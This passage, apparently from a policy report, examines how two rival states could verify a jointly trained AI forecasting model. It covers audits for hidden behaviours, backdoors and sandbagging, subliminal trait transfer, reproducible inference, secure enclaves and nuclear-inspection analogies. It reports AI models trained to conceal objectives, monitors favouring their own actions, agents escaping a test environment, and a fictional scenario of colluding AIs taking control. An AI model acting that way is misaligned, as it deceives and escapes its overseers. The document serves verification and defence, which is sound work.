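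They could try something similar without a proof. State B's own model could reword each question and its articles in several random ways before the shared model reads them, and State A's model could do the same for half of the runs. Rewording should destroy a trigger that depends on exact characters, but it would not remove one that depends on the subject, such as the name of a strait, because any faithful rewording would keep the subject.

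### Searching models for behaviour that somebody hid

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The model was trying to score well with the automated graders used in its training, including by exploiting their flaws, and Anthropic had also trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only send the model questions, a difference that Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) stress in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

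One exercise with four teams is weak evidence, but it is encouraging for States A and B, which both hold the weights and the data. In another exercise the same year, Taylor and colleagues found that questioning models was not enough on its own to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test. They gave each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each copy not to confess, which made 56 models in all. One of the behaviours, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, is close to what State B fears.

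An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and one correct guess counted as success. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped less, and one intended to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

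The hardest models to investigate were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The agent's average success rate on them was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A government that wanted to hide a slant would presumably train its model this way.

These rates may not carry over to the shared model. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours from such narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise in more diffuse ways.

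State B's testers could copy one of the successful techniques. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everybody else, and ordinary chat rarely revealed this. When a tool made the models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. Testers could have the shared model write questions instead of answering them, and check whether one ministry or one phrase turned up too often.

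How much access testers need depends on what they are looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured how well an auditor could estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Asking more questions and using more computing power helped the auditor more than seeing the classifier's internal workings. A national slant is also a gap between two groups, so State B can look for one mainly by asking many questions. In tests of whether four large language models were lying, seeing one internal layer made an important difference, but seeing more layers did not always help with kinds of lie that were new to the detector.

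Testers can also use the training record to compare the model's weights before and after late training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method for isolating a planted behaviour in the difference between two such sets of weights.

Outside investigators rarely get this much access. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address seven agreed questions but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. State B should not accept an inspection on those terms.

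### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspectors who read every late-stage training example could still miss a slant. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed any reference to the obsession and trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy sometimes became fond of cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Backdoors can also pass between models in this way, according to work cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

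Developers often have AI models write the examples used late in training. If a slanted copy of the shared model wrote State A's share, State B's inspectors could read every example and find nothing wrong.

Researchers disagree about how closely related the teacher and student models must be for a preference to transfer. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between separately trained models, though usually much less. In their tests of small models with 160 million parameters, when teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than every control model,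 and the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 per cent of students did so, and the median increase was 0.8 points, although the largest was 61.1 points.

The cause is also in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training small adapters instead of the whole model, but Tang and colleagues also saw it without adapters. In their small models, lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference. A statistician might therefore notice something in such lists that a reader would miss. These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and a slant in forecasts about a maritime dispute may not spread as easily.

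The simplest precaution is to ban late-stage training examples written by any relative of the shared model, unless both states generate the text themselves from approved weights and prompts. The provenance entries should already name the AI model that wrote each document. This ban may not be enough, since *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, describes one form of subliminal poisoning that passes between different base models and persists even when the text is completely paraphrased.

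### US government tests of Chinese models

The best-known official tests for national slant come from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese.

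That December, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7 per cent when they were in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Neither CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 nor its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July gave a score for political slant.

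Critics made two fair points about the September report. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, objected on its blog that somebody has to make an editorial judgement about which narratives are misleading. *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an opinion essay, pointed out that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or malicious code. A model that repeats official positions is slanted or censored, but repeating them does not show that anybody sabotaged it.

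For rivals, the more basic problem is that one side chose both the questions and the marking scheme. Private testers have not solved this. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, written for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models, varying the language and what the models were told about the user. The results were mixed. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. But Ozerov's definition of a pro-China lean includes describing the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", and Beijing is unlikely to accept that standard as neutral.

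American models can also be slanted. Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world* reported in August 2026 that major chatbots described Beijing's leadership more favourably when asked in Chinese.

Opinions about a government also differ from forecasts. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan come closer to testing forecasts by giving DeepSeek's model more than 400 crisis scenarios based on a database of real disputes between states. Its preferences resembled those of other models known to favour escalation. But they tested what the model would recommend, and a model with hawkish preferences might still forecast accurately.

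CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when the request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This looks like a backdoor because certain words set it off, but it could also be an accidental result of training the model to avoid those subjects.

### Swapping the countries' names

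Testers can check a model for slant between States A and B with a name swap. They write an invented incident, get a forecast, exchange the two countries and ask again. If the text supplies all the relevant facts, the two forecasts should match, whatever the right answer is. The test doesn't require a marking scheme for political opinions, which the two states would have trouble agreeing on.

In one scenario, a patrol boat from State A has followed a freighter from State B for three days, and the freighter has ignored two radio calls. The system gives an 11 per cent chance that the patrol boat's crew will board the freighter within a week. When the two states are swapped, the system gives a 17 per cent chance.

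One pair proves little because forecasts vary from run to run, so the testers write 200 scenarios. Suppose the average forecast is 12 per cent when State A's navy might do the boarding and 16 per cent when State B's might. If the gaps in the individual pairs have a standard deviation of 14 points, the average gap has a standard error of

14/√200 ≈ 1 point.

The average gap of 4 points is about four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The testers would need about 750 scenarios to measure the gap to within 1 point with 95 per cent confidence.

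Asking the same question about two made-up countries shows which real country's name is shifting the forecast. If the forecasts for the made-up countries average 13 per cent, the model lowers its forecast by 1 percentage point for State A and raises it by 3 for State B.

The gap could still reflect a real difference, since State B's navy may board more ships. The testers can add a sentence to every scenario stating that each navy has boarded ten ships in the past decade. If the gap shrinks to 1 point, most of it came from the model's estimates of the two navies' records, which the states can check against the facts. If the gap stays at 4 points, something else is causing it, and the states should look for the cause in the documents.

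A ship's name or a port in a scenario can reveal the country even after a swap, so the testers must swap those too. Some models can also detect a test and behave differently, so the testers should mix in altered versions of real incidents. Each state should write half of the scenarios and keep them secret until the weights are final.

### Asking in both languages

The testers can repeat the swap in the other state's language. The results might look like this:

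| Language of the question | State A's navy boards | State B's navy boards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's | 12% | 16% | −4 points |
| State B's | 15% | 13% | +2 points |
| Average of both | 13.5% | 14.5% | −1 point |

In this example, the model favours the navy of the country whose language is used, probably because it learned each language largely from that country's press. Asking every question in both languages and averaging the answers would remove most of the gap. Both states should approve both wordings first, since translating "inspect" as "seize" could produce a gap by itself.

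### Checking that related probabilities agree

Suppose the system gives a 6 per cent chance of a boarding this year and a 30 per cent chance that, if a boarding happens, somebody fires a shot. The chance of a boarding with shots should then be 0.06 × 0.30, or 1.8 per cent. If the system gives 5 per cent when asked directly, at least one of the three figures is wrong.

Models without a hidden slant also give inconsistent probabilities, so testers should compare how often this happens on disputed subjects and on unrelated ones. Consistency checks could expose a clumsy backdoor. If its trigger depends on a strait's name, a question that names the strait may get a different answer from one that gives only its coordinates. A consistently slanted model would pass these checks, because wrong probabilities can still agree with one another.

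The testers should use the forecasts from before the final adjustment, because the adjustment can itself break these rules. Suppose a question has three possible outcomes and the model gives each a one-in-three chance. With *a* at 1.5 and *b* at zero, the adjustment formula turns each chance into 26 per cent, so the three add up to 78 per cent instead of 100.

### Comparing with models each side trained alone

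Each state can also train its own model on documents it chose alone. Anything planted only in the shared collection would not affect these models. If State A's model forecasts a 5 per cent chance of the boarding and State B's forecasts 12 per cent, a forecast of 8 per cent from the shared model is unremarkable, but a forecast of 2 per cent would deserve a closer look. The shared model might still be right in that case, because it might have better evidence.

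Neither state would have to reveal its private model. State B could use its model to decide which shared forecasts to question, then make its case with evidence that State A can check. A private model may have its own slant, so a disagreement with the shared model is a reason to investigate but does not prove that anybody cheated.

### When both sides' auditors share a fault

People will not have time to do all this testing themselves, so both states will use AI models to write scenarios, search documents and question the shared model. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, imagines how such reliance could go wrong. In one ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs, which secretly pursue their own aims, jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a peace treaty between the two countries. Each government relies on its own AI for advice about the design, and both AIs support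 it because they have arranged for Consensus-1 to serve them. Both governments lose control as a result, even though neither has cheated the other.

Consensus-1 also appears in a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, where it enforces a treaty that divides up resources. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the story treated Consensus-1 as an impartial arbiter and wrongly assumed that "the Humans remain the Admins".

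Real auditing models could make the same mistakes without colluding. They learn from much of the same web text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that AI monitors were up to five times more likely to approve an action when it appeared to be their own. If each state's auditor misses a backdoor 20 per cent of the time and the misses are independent, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. If three-quarters of each auditor's misses come from a fault they share, the second auditor adds little, because both will miss the backdoor about 15 per cent of the time.

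Many of the checks do not depend on an AI's judgement. People can compare hashes, swap two names in a question to see whether the forecast changes, and check that probabilities add up. In *AI 2027* the AIs both design the system and vouch for it, whereas here people would choose the design and could repeat these tests. If an auditing model reports a trigger, a person can try it, but they cannot verify an all-clear in the same way.

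The two states can reduce that problem by using auditors with different origins. An older, weaker model may miss more, but it is less likely to share a newer model's faults or to have aims of its own.

The governments can also measure how often the auditors fail. Each state could secretly rig several copies of the shared model, mix them with clean ones and have the other state's auditors examine them all, much as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their 56 models. If the auditors found 18 of 20 planted faults, an all-clear from them would be meaningful evidence, but it would be very weak evidence if they found only 5. However, people would choose the faults for these trials, and a fault that two auditing models share by accident might not resemble any of them.

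## Showing that a forecast came from the agreed model

Even after State B's auditors have spent months testing the approved weights, State A could answer the boarding question with a different model or enter a number by hand. If both states hold the weights and can see the question, each can check for this by running the forecast on its own machines and comparing the results. If State A keeps the weights secret, or State B does not want to reveal its question, they need hardware or a building that both trust, which is much harder to get.

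### Running the forecast on both sides

Before each forecast, the states record everything that affects the result: the wording of the question, the prompt, the articles, the hash of the weights, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. They then draw a random seed together, as they did for training, so that both machines make the same random choices and should produce the same text.

The joint seed also stops State A from running the question fifty times and publishing the five answers it likes best, because only the five runs generated from the agreed seed count. The states must draw the seed last, because if State A knew it while it could still edit the prompt, it could try small changes until it got an answer it liked.

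Rerunning forecasts costs very little. Suppose each run involves 100,000 tokens of articles and reasoning. At two operations per weight per token, that takes 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 15 seconds on one chip. With five runs for each of the year's 1,000 questions, State B would need about 21 chip-hours, or $42 at the price used earlier. Chips generate text more slowly than they process input, but even at a tenth of this speed the cost would be about $400.

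### Why identical questions can get different answers

Two machines with the same weights, inputs and seed can still write different texts. As in training, the cause is rounding, which depends on the order of the additions. A server usually processes requests in batches, and its software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. If State A's server processes the boarding question along with thirty others and State B's server processes it alone, the results may differ in the last digits. This usually has no effect on the text, but when two candidates for the next token are almost tied, the difference can decide between them. After that, the two texts can diverge completely and end in different probabilities.

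*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that batch size was the main reason a model could answer the same request differently. Many engineers had blamed processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. The company's researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They had the model always take the most likely token, so chance should have played no part, and each answer was 1,000 tokens long.

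The researchers got 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

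The new repeatable software was slower, taking 55 seconds to handle 1,000 requests on a smaller model, or 42 seconds after one improvement, compared with 26 seconds for the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported a slowdown of about 34 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for the Thinking Machines version. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach. LLM-42 instead generates text at full speed, replays the tokens in a fixed pattern and corrects any that differ. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that LLM-42's slowdown is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable answers.

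States A and B can avoid the batch problem by running each question alone, in a batch of one. This would be impractical for a company with millions of customers, but two governments with 5,000 runs a year can do it. They could also use ordinary batches and keep better records. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that standard software on NVIDIA chips gives bit-exact results at full speed if the second party knows five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was split between chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. The exceptions were a few models with compressed weights, whose software let processors add their results in whatever order they finished.

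Engineers have also begun to check repeatability systematically. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system that passed all 5,488 bit-by-bit comparisons on seven models, covering different batch sizes and several ways of splitting up a request. But guarantees of repeatability usually apply to only one set-up. *BlockLock* (2026), for example, treats each type of chip as a separate deployment with its own guarantee.

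Matching results across different chips is harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of NVIDIA chip, but only for a model's linear layers, which do its large multiplications. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of a chip. The program exactly matched four types of NVIDIA chip for one of the two main building blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model. For the other, more complicated block, it matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared in a text of 4,000 tokens.

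With such a program, State B could check State A's forecasts without owning any of State A's chips. Nobody has yet published one for Huawei's chips, though Cankaya expects the method to work on other makers' chips. The two states could also use the exact arithmetic some researchers have developed for training. A sixfold slowdown would be expensive in training, but here it would raise the yearly bill from $42 to about $250.

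### Checks that allow for small differences

If an exact match is out of reach, State B can test whether State A's text is close enough to what the model would have written. In the method described in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), State B feeds the finished text into its own copy of the model and calculates which token the model would have chosen at each point with the same seed. In the paper's experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. Where the tokens differ, State B measures how far State A's token scored below the model's choice. Rounding changes the choice only when the top scores are nearly tied, so a large gap suggests a different model or different settings.

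This test could identify, from only 300 tokens, a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each, a common way to save money. It can also catch accidents. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. *IMMACULATE* (2026) takes a similar approach but compares the answer with an ideal calculation at full precision. Rounding errors form a predictable pattern around that ideal, and a substituted model does not fit the pattern.

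The test is weaker when the two parties use different chips. For one 30-billion-parameter model, Karvonen and colleagues' standard test could no longer reliably detect the two smallest changes they tried, which were a slight increase in the randomness of its token choices and a fault that made it pick at random between its top two tokens 1 per cent of the time. Both became detectable again when the checker used the same set-up as the provider, or when the test gave more weight to rare large gaps.

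Karvonen and colleagues were mainly concerned with suppliers that cut corners on every answer, but a government that wants to rig a forecast needs to change only the probability at the end. In a text of 500 tokens, up to ten might differ between two machines even if nobody cheats. If State A can choose between two candidates at each of those ten places, it can produce about 1,000 texts. Many of them would pass the test, and State A could publish the one with the most convenient probability. The states should therefore use tolerance checks to find faults and substituted models, and insist on exact reruns for any forecast that matters. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper on repeatable answers, argues that exactness also lets the parties settle a dispute by checking whether two results are equal.

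Another version of the test compares the model's internal values instead of its words, and it detected the compressed model from two tokens. But it shows only that the values match the text. State A could write the text by hand, run it through the approved model and record genuine values.

### Forecasts from a secret model

Reruns are impossible if State A is ahead in AI and will not hand over its best model, or if State B wants to ask a question that would reveal what its spies know. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle protect both secrets, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 15 days, and the model in the running example is more than four times as large.

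Secure enclaves are much faster, and some NVIDIA chips already offer one. Suppose State A owns the machine and the weights, and State B has a secret question. The exchange would go roughly as follows.

1. At the factory, the chip maker puts a secret signing key inside the chip and issues a certificate for it, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. State A loads the forecasting program and the weights into the enclave, and the chip hashes both.
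3. State B sends a random number. The chip signs a statement containing that number and the hashes. The number proves that the statement is new, so State A cannot reuse one from last month.
4. State B checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the approved ones.
5. State B encrypts its question so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave decrypts the question, runs the model, signs a record that links the answer to the question and the weights, and erases its working memory.

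If everything works, State A never sees the question and State B never sees the weights. But State B has to trust the chip maker, which could keep a copy of the signing key or build a hidden flaw into the chip. It also has to trust that the maker's government won't order the company to do either. This is a serious obstacle when China has to rely on an American chip or the United States on a Chinese one.

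State B must also trust the machine's owner, who can open the case and connect instruments to the circuits. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated the leading enclaves. A state hosting the machine has better laboratories than those researchers and as much time as it likes. If State A extracted the signing key, it could read State B's secret questions. It could also attribute any number it chose to the approved model and sign that statement with a valid signature.

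Moving the machine to State B would only reverse the problem, since State B could then steal the weights. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states. Two rivals should therefore treat an enclave as an extra safeguard on a machine that neither controls alone.

### A jointly guarded room and recorders on the cables

The most direct way to keep either state from controlling the machine alone is to guard it together. Both states would post guards, install cameras and put their own seals on the doors. State A would bring in its weights and State B its question, and only the forecast and an agreed record would leave. At the end the guards would destroy everything that had stored data.

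States would still have to build such places, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that checking workloads on a jointly trusted cluster "requires R&D". However, such assessments concern the oversight of very large AI projects, such as those Baker and colleagues consider, which use thousands of chips for months. A model with 30 billion parameters fits on one server with eight chips, so States A and B would need to secure a room rather than a data centre.

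The states would still have to agree on whose server to put in the room. Each could supply one, with a forecast released only if both servers produced the same text. They would also have to agree on who makes the outer casing, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. A state that knew a secret way through its own enclosure would still have to get through its rival's.

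Recorders on the network cables would let State A keep the machine on its own territory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing one on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. State B's recorder hashes all the traffic and sends State B only the hashes. A glass splitter copies the light in the outgoing fibre, so State A can confirm that nothing except hashes leaves. The splitter has no electronics in which anyone could hide a flaw, and neither state has to trust the other's processors.

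State B can later pick any hash and require State A to produce the data behind it. State A cannot substitute a different forecast, because its hash would not match. But a matching hash does not show that the approved model generated the forecast. To check that, somebody must rerun the forecast on the approved model in a guarded room where the weights are safe. The recorder reduces the work done in that room but does not remove the need for it.

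Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have not yet tested the full set-up, and it works only if guards make sure the building has no other connection.

If State B can rerun only some forecasts and chooses them purely at random, it would probably miss a single faked forecast on the question that matters most. Random spot checks of training have the same weakness. State B should therefore rerun every forecast it intends to act on, and choose the rest of its reruns at random.

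Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would place a second processor next to the AI chip, inside a sealed case. This processor would monitor the chip, sign records of the chip's work and erase its own secrets if anybody broke in. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed the technology as needing research and development.

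Baker and colleagues see advantages in such add-on devices because engineers can design them for security from the start, though the strongest versions would require changes to the hardware around the AI chip. Security features inside the chip could reveal the most about what it is doing, but they depend on suppliers that a rival may not trust, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. The methods closest to being ready rely on people. Two governments could protect whistleblowers and interview technicians now, but nobody knows how well this would work if only a few loyal officials took part in the cheating.

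### What warhead inspectors learned about shared devices

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. A country that promises to dismantle a warhead must show that the object in the container is a warhead without revealing its design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object's radiation, analyses it internally and shows only whether the object passes or fails. The host must be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure the host has not rigged the result.

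Norway and the United Kingdom began to develop an information barrier together in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) describes two prototypes, one built in each country to a jointly agreed design. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that the prototypes had their first field test in June 2009, during an exercise at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. A later version checks whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed threshold (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015). The team tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014. They wrote the software twice, once in a fairly readable language and once in instructions close to the processor's own, to learn which version was easier to check.

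The two governments concluded that designing a device together can help both sides trust it, but they called theirs a research tool. Each side had to check that the equipment was genuine and then guard it against tampering, and both tasks were elaborate and slow.

Exercises with people playing hosts and inspectors revealed other difficulties. In 2010, Norwegians acted as inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. The hosts would not explain how the warhead container was made or provide plans of the building, so the inspectors could not judge whether the hosts could fool the detector. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an exercise run by the United States and Britain in 2010 and 2011, in which the two sides fell out because the monitors had not expected to have to justify their checks on the equipment. States A and B should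 agree in advance which checks each may carry out without giving a reason.

Delegates at a 2011 workshop in London asked how inspectors can know that the object that first enters the system is what the host says it is. They called this the initialization problem, and a secret model presents the same problem. If State B has never held the weights, a matching hash shows only that State A is using the same file as last time. It doesn't show how State A trained the model, unless inspectors checked that file in the guarded room first.

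By 2019, after almost thirty years of work, no information barrier had won wide acceptance. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. They therefore built a detector around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s. The processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip and mapped its entire circuit. Its designers are also very unlikely to have planted a flaw for cheating in warhead inspections, because nobody was planning such inspections at the time.

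The old computer was fast enough, taking two to three minutes to record 262,144 flashes of radiation, sort them by energy into 12 groups and compare the totals with those from a reference object. In 150 measurements of each, it clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added. The tests used these laboratory sources instead of real warheads. Inspectors would also still need to confirm that a particular chip was genuine. One method Kütt and Glaser planned to explore was comparing X-ray images of the chip with the known circuit.

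A processor like this is too slow to run a language model. The 6502 runs at a million clock ticks a second, so even if it completed one operation per tick, which it can't, a single run of the boarding question would take about 190 years. But States A and B could use one to control what leaves the guarded room. It could compare the hashes from the two servers, average five probabilities and send out the result only if the hashes matched. Modern chips would still do the forecasting, but their only connection to the outside would be through the 6502.

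### Letting the other side choose among copies

The two states also need to know that the computer they use matches the approved design. State A will not accept one that State B prepared alone, because it might record secrets, and State B has the opposite worry. In the 2010 exercise in Britain, according to the UK government (2012), the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection.

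To do the same, State A could build ten copies, and State B would draw lots to decide which copy to use and which to take apart. State A could not know beforehand whether a rigged copy would be used or taken apart. State B's engineers would never need to open the copy in use, which might by then contain secrets.

Suppose State A has rigged one of the ten copies, and State B's engineers always recognise a rigged copy when they open it.

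| Copies State B takes apart | It finds the rigged copy | The rigged copy is in use | The rigged copy stays in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Opening more copies doesn't change State A's one-in-ten chance of getting the rigged copy into use, but it makes State A far more likely to be caught. If State B opens all nine copies not in use, it will catch State A nine times in ten. Rigging two copies would be worse for State A, because State B would then be certain to find at least one. With 100 copies and one rigged, State A's chance of success would fall to 1 per cent.

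Nine clean copies do not prove that the tenth is clean. If State B had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that State A had rigged exactly one copy, it should now put the chance that the copy in use is rigged at

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 per cent.

Random choice can also protect large purchases of AI chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if a factory's output includes 1,000 rigged chips, testing one chip in a thousand at random gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one rigged chip. They suggest assigning chips to buyers at random, so that nobody can steer a rigged batch to a particular customer.

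But this method finds only copies that differ from the approved design. If the design itself has a hidden flaw, all ten copies will have it, and the nine that State B takes apart will still match the plans. Aarne and Petrie mention a long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency built subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards, even though other people could study the designs. They recommend that rivals design such devices together and justify every choice to each other, which would be much easier for a chip with 4,237 transistors than for one with billions.

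## Handling questions, live news and secret intelligence

A model with no hidden slant can still give a misleading forecast if one side controls the questions or news it is given. Inspecting the model's weights would not reveal this, and State B would get the same misleading number if it reran the forecast on the same inputs. States A and B can agree on questions and news sources in advance. Secret intelligence is harder to handle, because each state would have to rely on evidence it is not allowed to see.

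### One raid and three questions

On 3 January 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, at his compound in Caracas. People had been betting on such events on Polymarket, a website where the price of a bet works as a probability. Three of its questions seemed to be about much the same thing.

| Question | What counted | Answer after the raid |
|---|---|---|
| Will the US invade Venezuela? | An offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela" | No |
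| Will US forces be in Venezuela? | US military personnel, including special forces, entering its land territory | Yes |
| Will Maduro be in US custody? | The US holding Maduro by the deadline | Yes |

The first two definitions come from the rules in Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?* and *US forces in Venezuela by...?*, and the third question appears in Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture* (2026). An honest system could have given sound forecasts of 1 per cent for the first question and 6 per cent for the third. A government that was planning the raid would much rather see the 1 per cent forecast published.

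Bettors had staked more than $10.5 million on the invasion question, Quartz reports, and some accused Polymarket of redefining "invasion" afterwards. The definition had been in the rules all along, but it depended on what the United States intended, and President Trump had just said that the Americans would "run" Venezuela. A rule based on whether soldiers crossed a border, rather than on intentions, mostly avoids such disputes.

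Deadlines matter as much as definitions. The answer to all three questions would have been no if the deadline had been 31 December, three days before the raid. Suppose the system puts the chance of a boarding within a year at 8 per cent. If the risk stays constant, the chance is about 2 per cent over three months and 34 per cent over five years. State A would prefer to publish the three-month figure and State B the five-year one.

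Somebody must also decide what happened. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes one disputed case. In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the bet required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Anonymous holders of a digital token had to decide the outcome by vote, and nine of them controlled half the votes.

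Even a rule that names a respected source can fail. In November 2025, a live map of the war in Ukraine briefly showed a false Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the edit coincided with the settlement of a Polymarket bet on the town's capture. Responsible Statecraft attributes the edit to an apparent intervention by someone on the staff of the Institute for the Study of War, the think tank that makes the map, and says that Polymarket paid the winners. The institute has since begun to mark the map while its staff are editing, and it stands by each day's version only after a note says that the changes are final. A settlement rule should therefore name both the source and the version that counts.

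### Agreeing on questions before anyone sees a forecast

The two states could choose the year's 1,000 questions as follows.

1. Each state proposes 400 questions, and the states draw the other 200 by lot from a list that outside researchers compile. Both publish a hash of their proposals before revealing them, so neither can tailor its list to the other's.
2. Neither state may strike out a question because it is embarrassing. Each gets a few refusals for questions that would expose a military weakness, and the states publish the number of refusals.
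3. A question about one state's conduct comes with a twin about the other's. If State B asks whether State A's navy will board a ship, the system also forecasts whether State B's navy will. Both count towards State B's 400.
4. The states write the settlement rules: the definitions, the deadline and its time zone, the sources in order of priority, and the answer if those sources conflict or fall silent.
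5. Lawyers from each state separately apply the rules to 20 invented incidents, such as a boarding with the captain's consent or one by the coast guard. If they disagree about any, the states rewrite the rules.
6. The states hash the final text, and only then does anyone run the model.

If the default answer in step 4 is that an unproven boarding did not happen, State A has a reason to hide the evidence, but the opposite default gives State B a reason to make a vague accusation. The states could require a minimum of evidence, such as a distress call and a position record, before the accused navy has to prove that no boarding took place.

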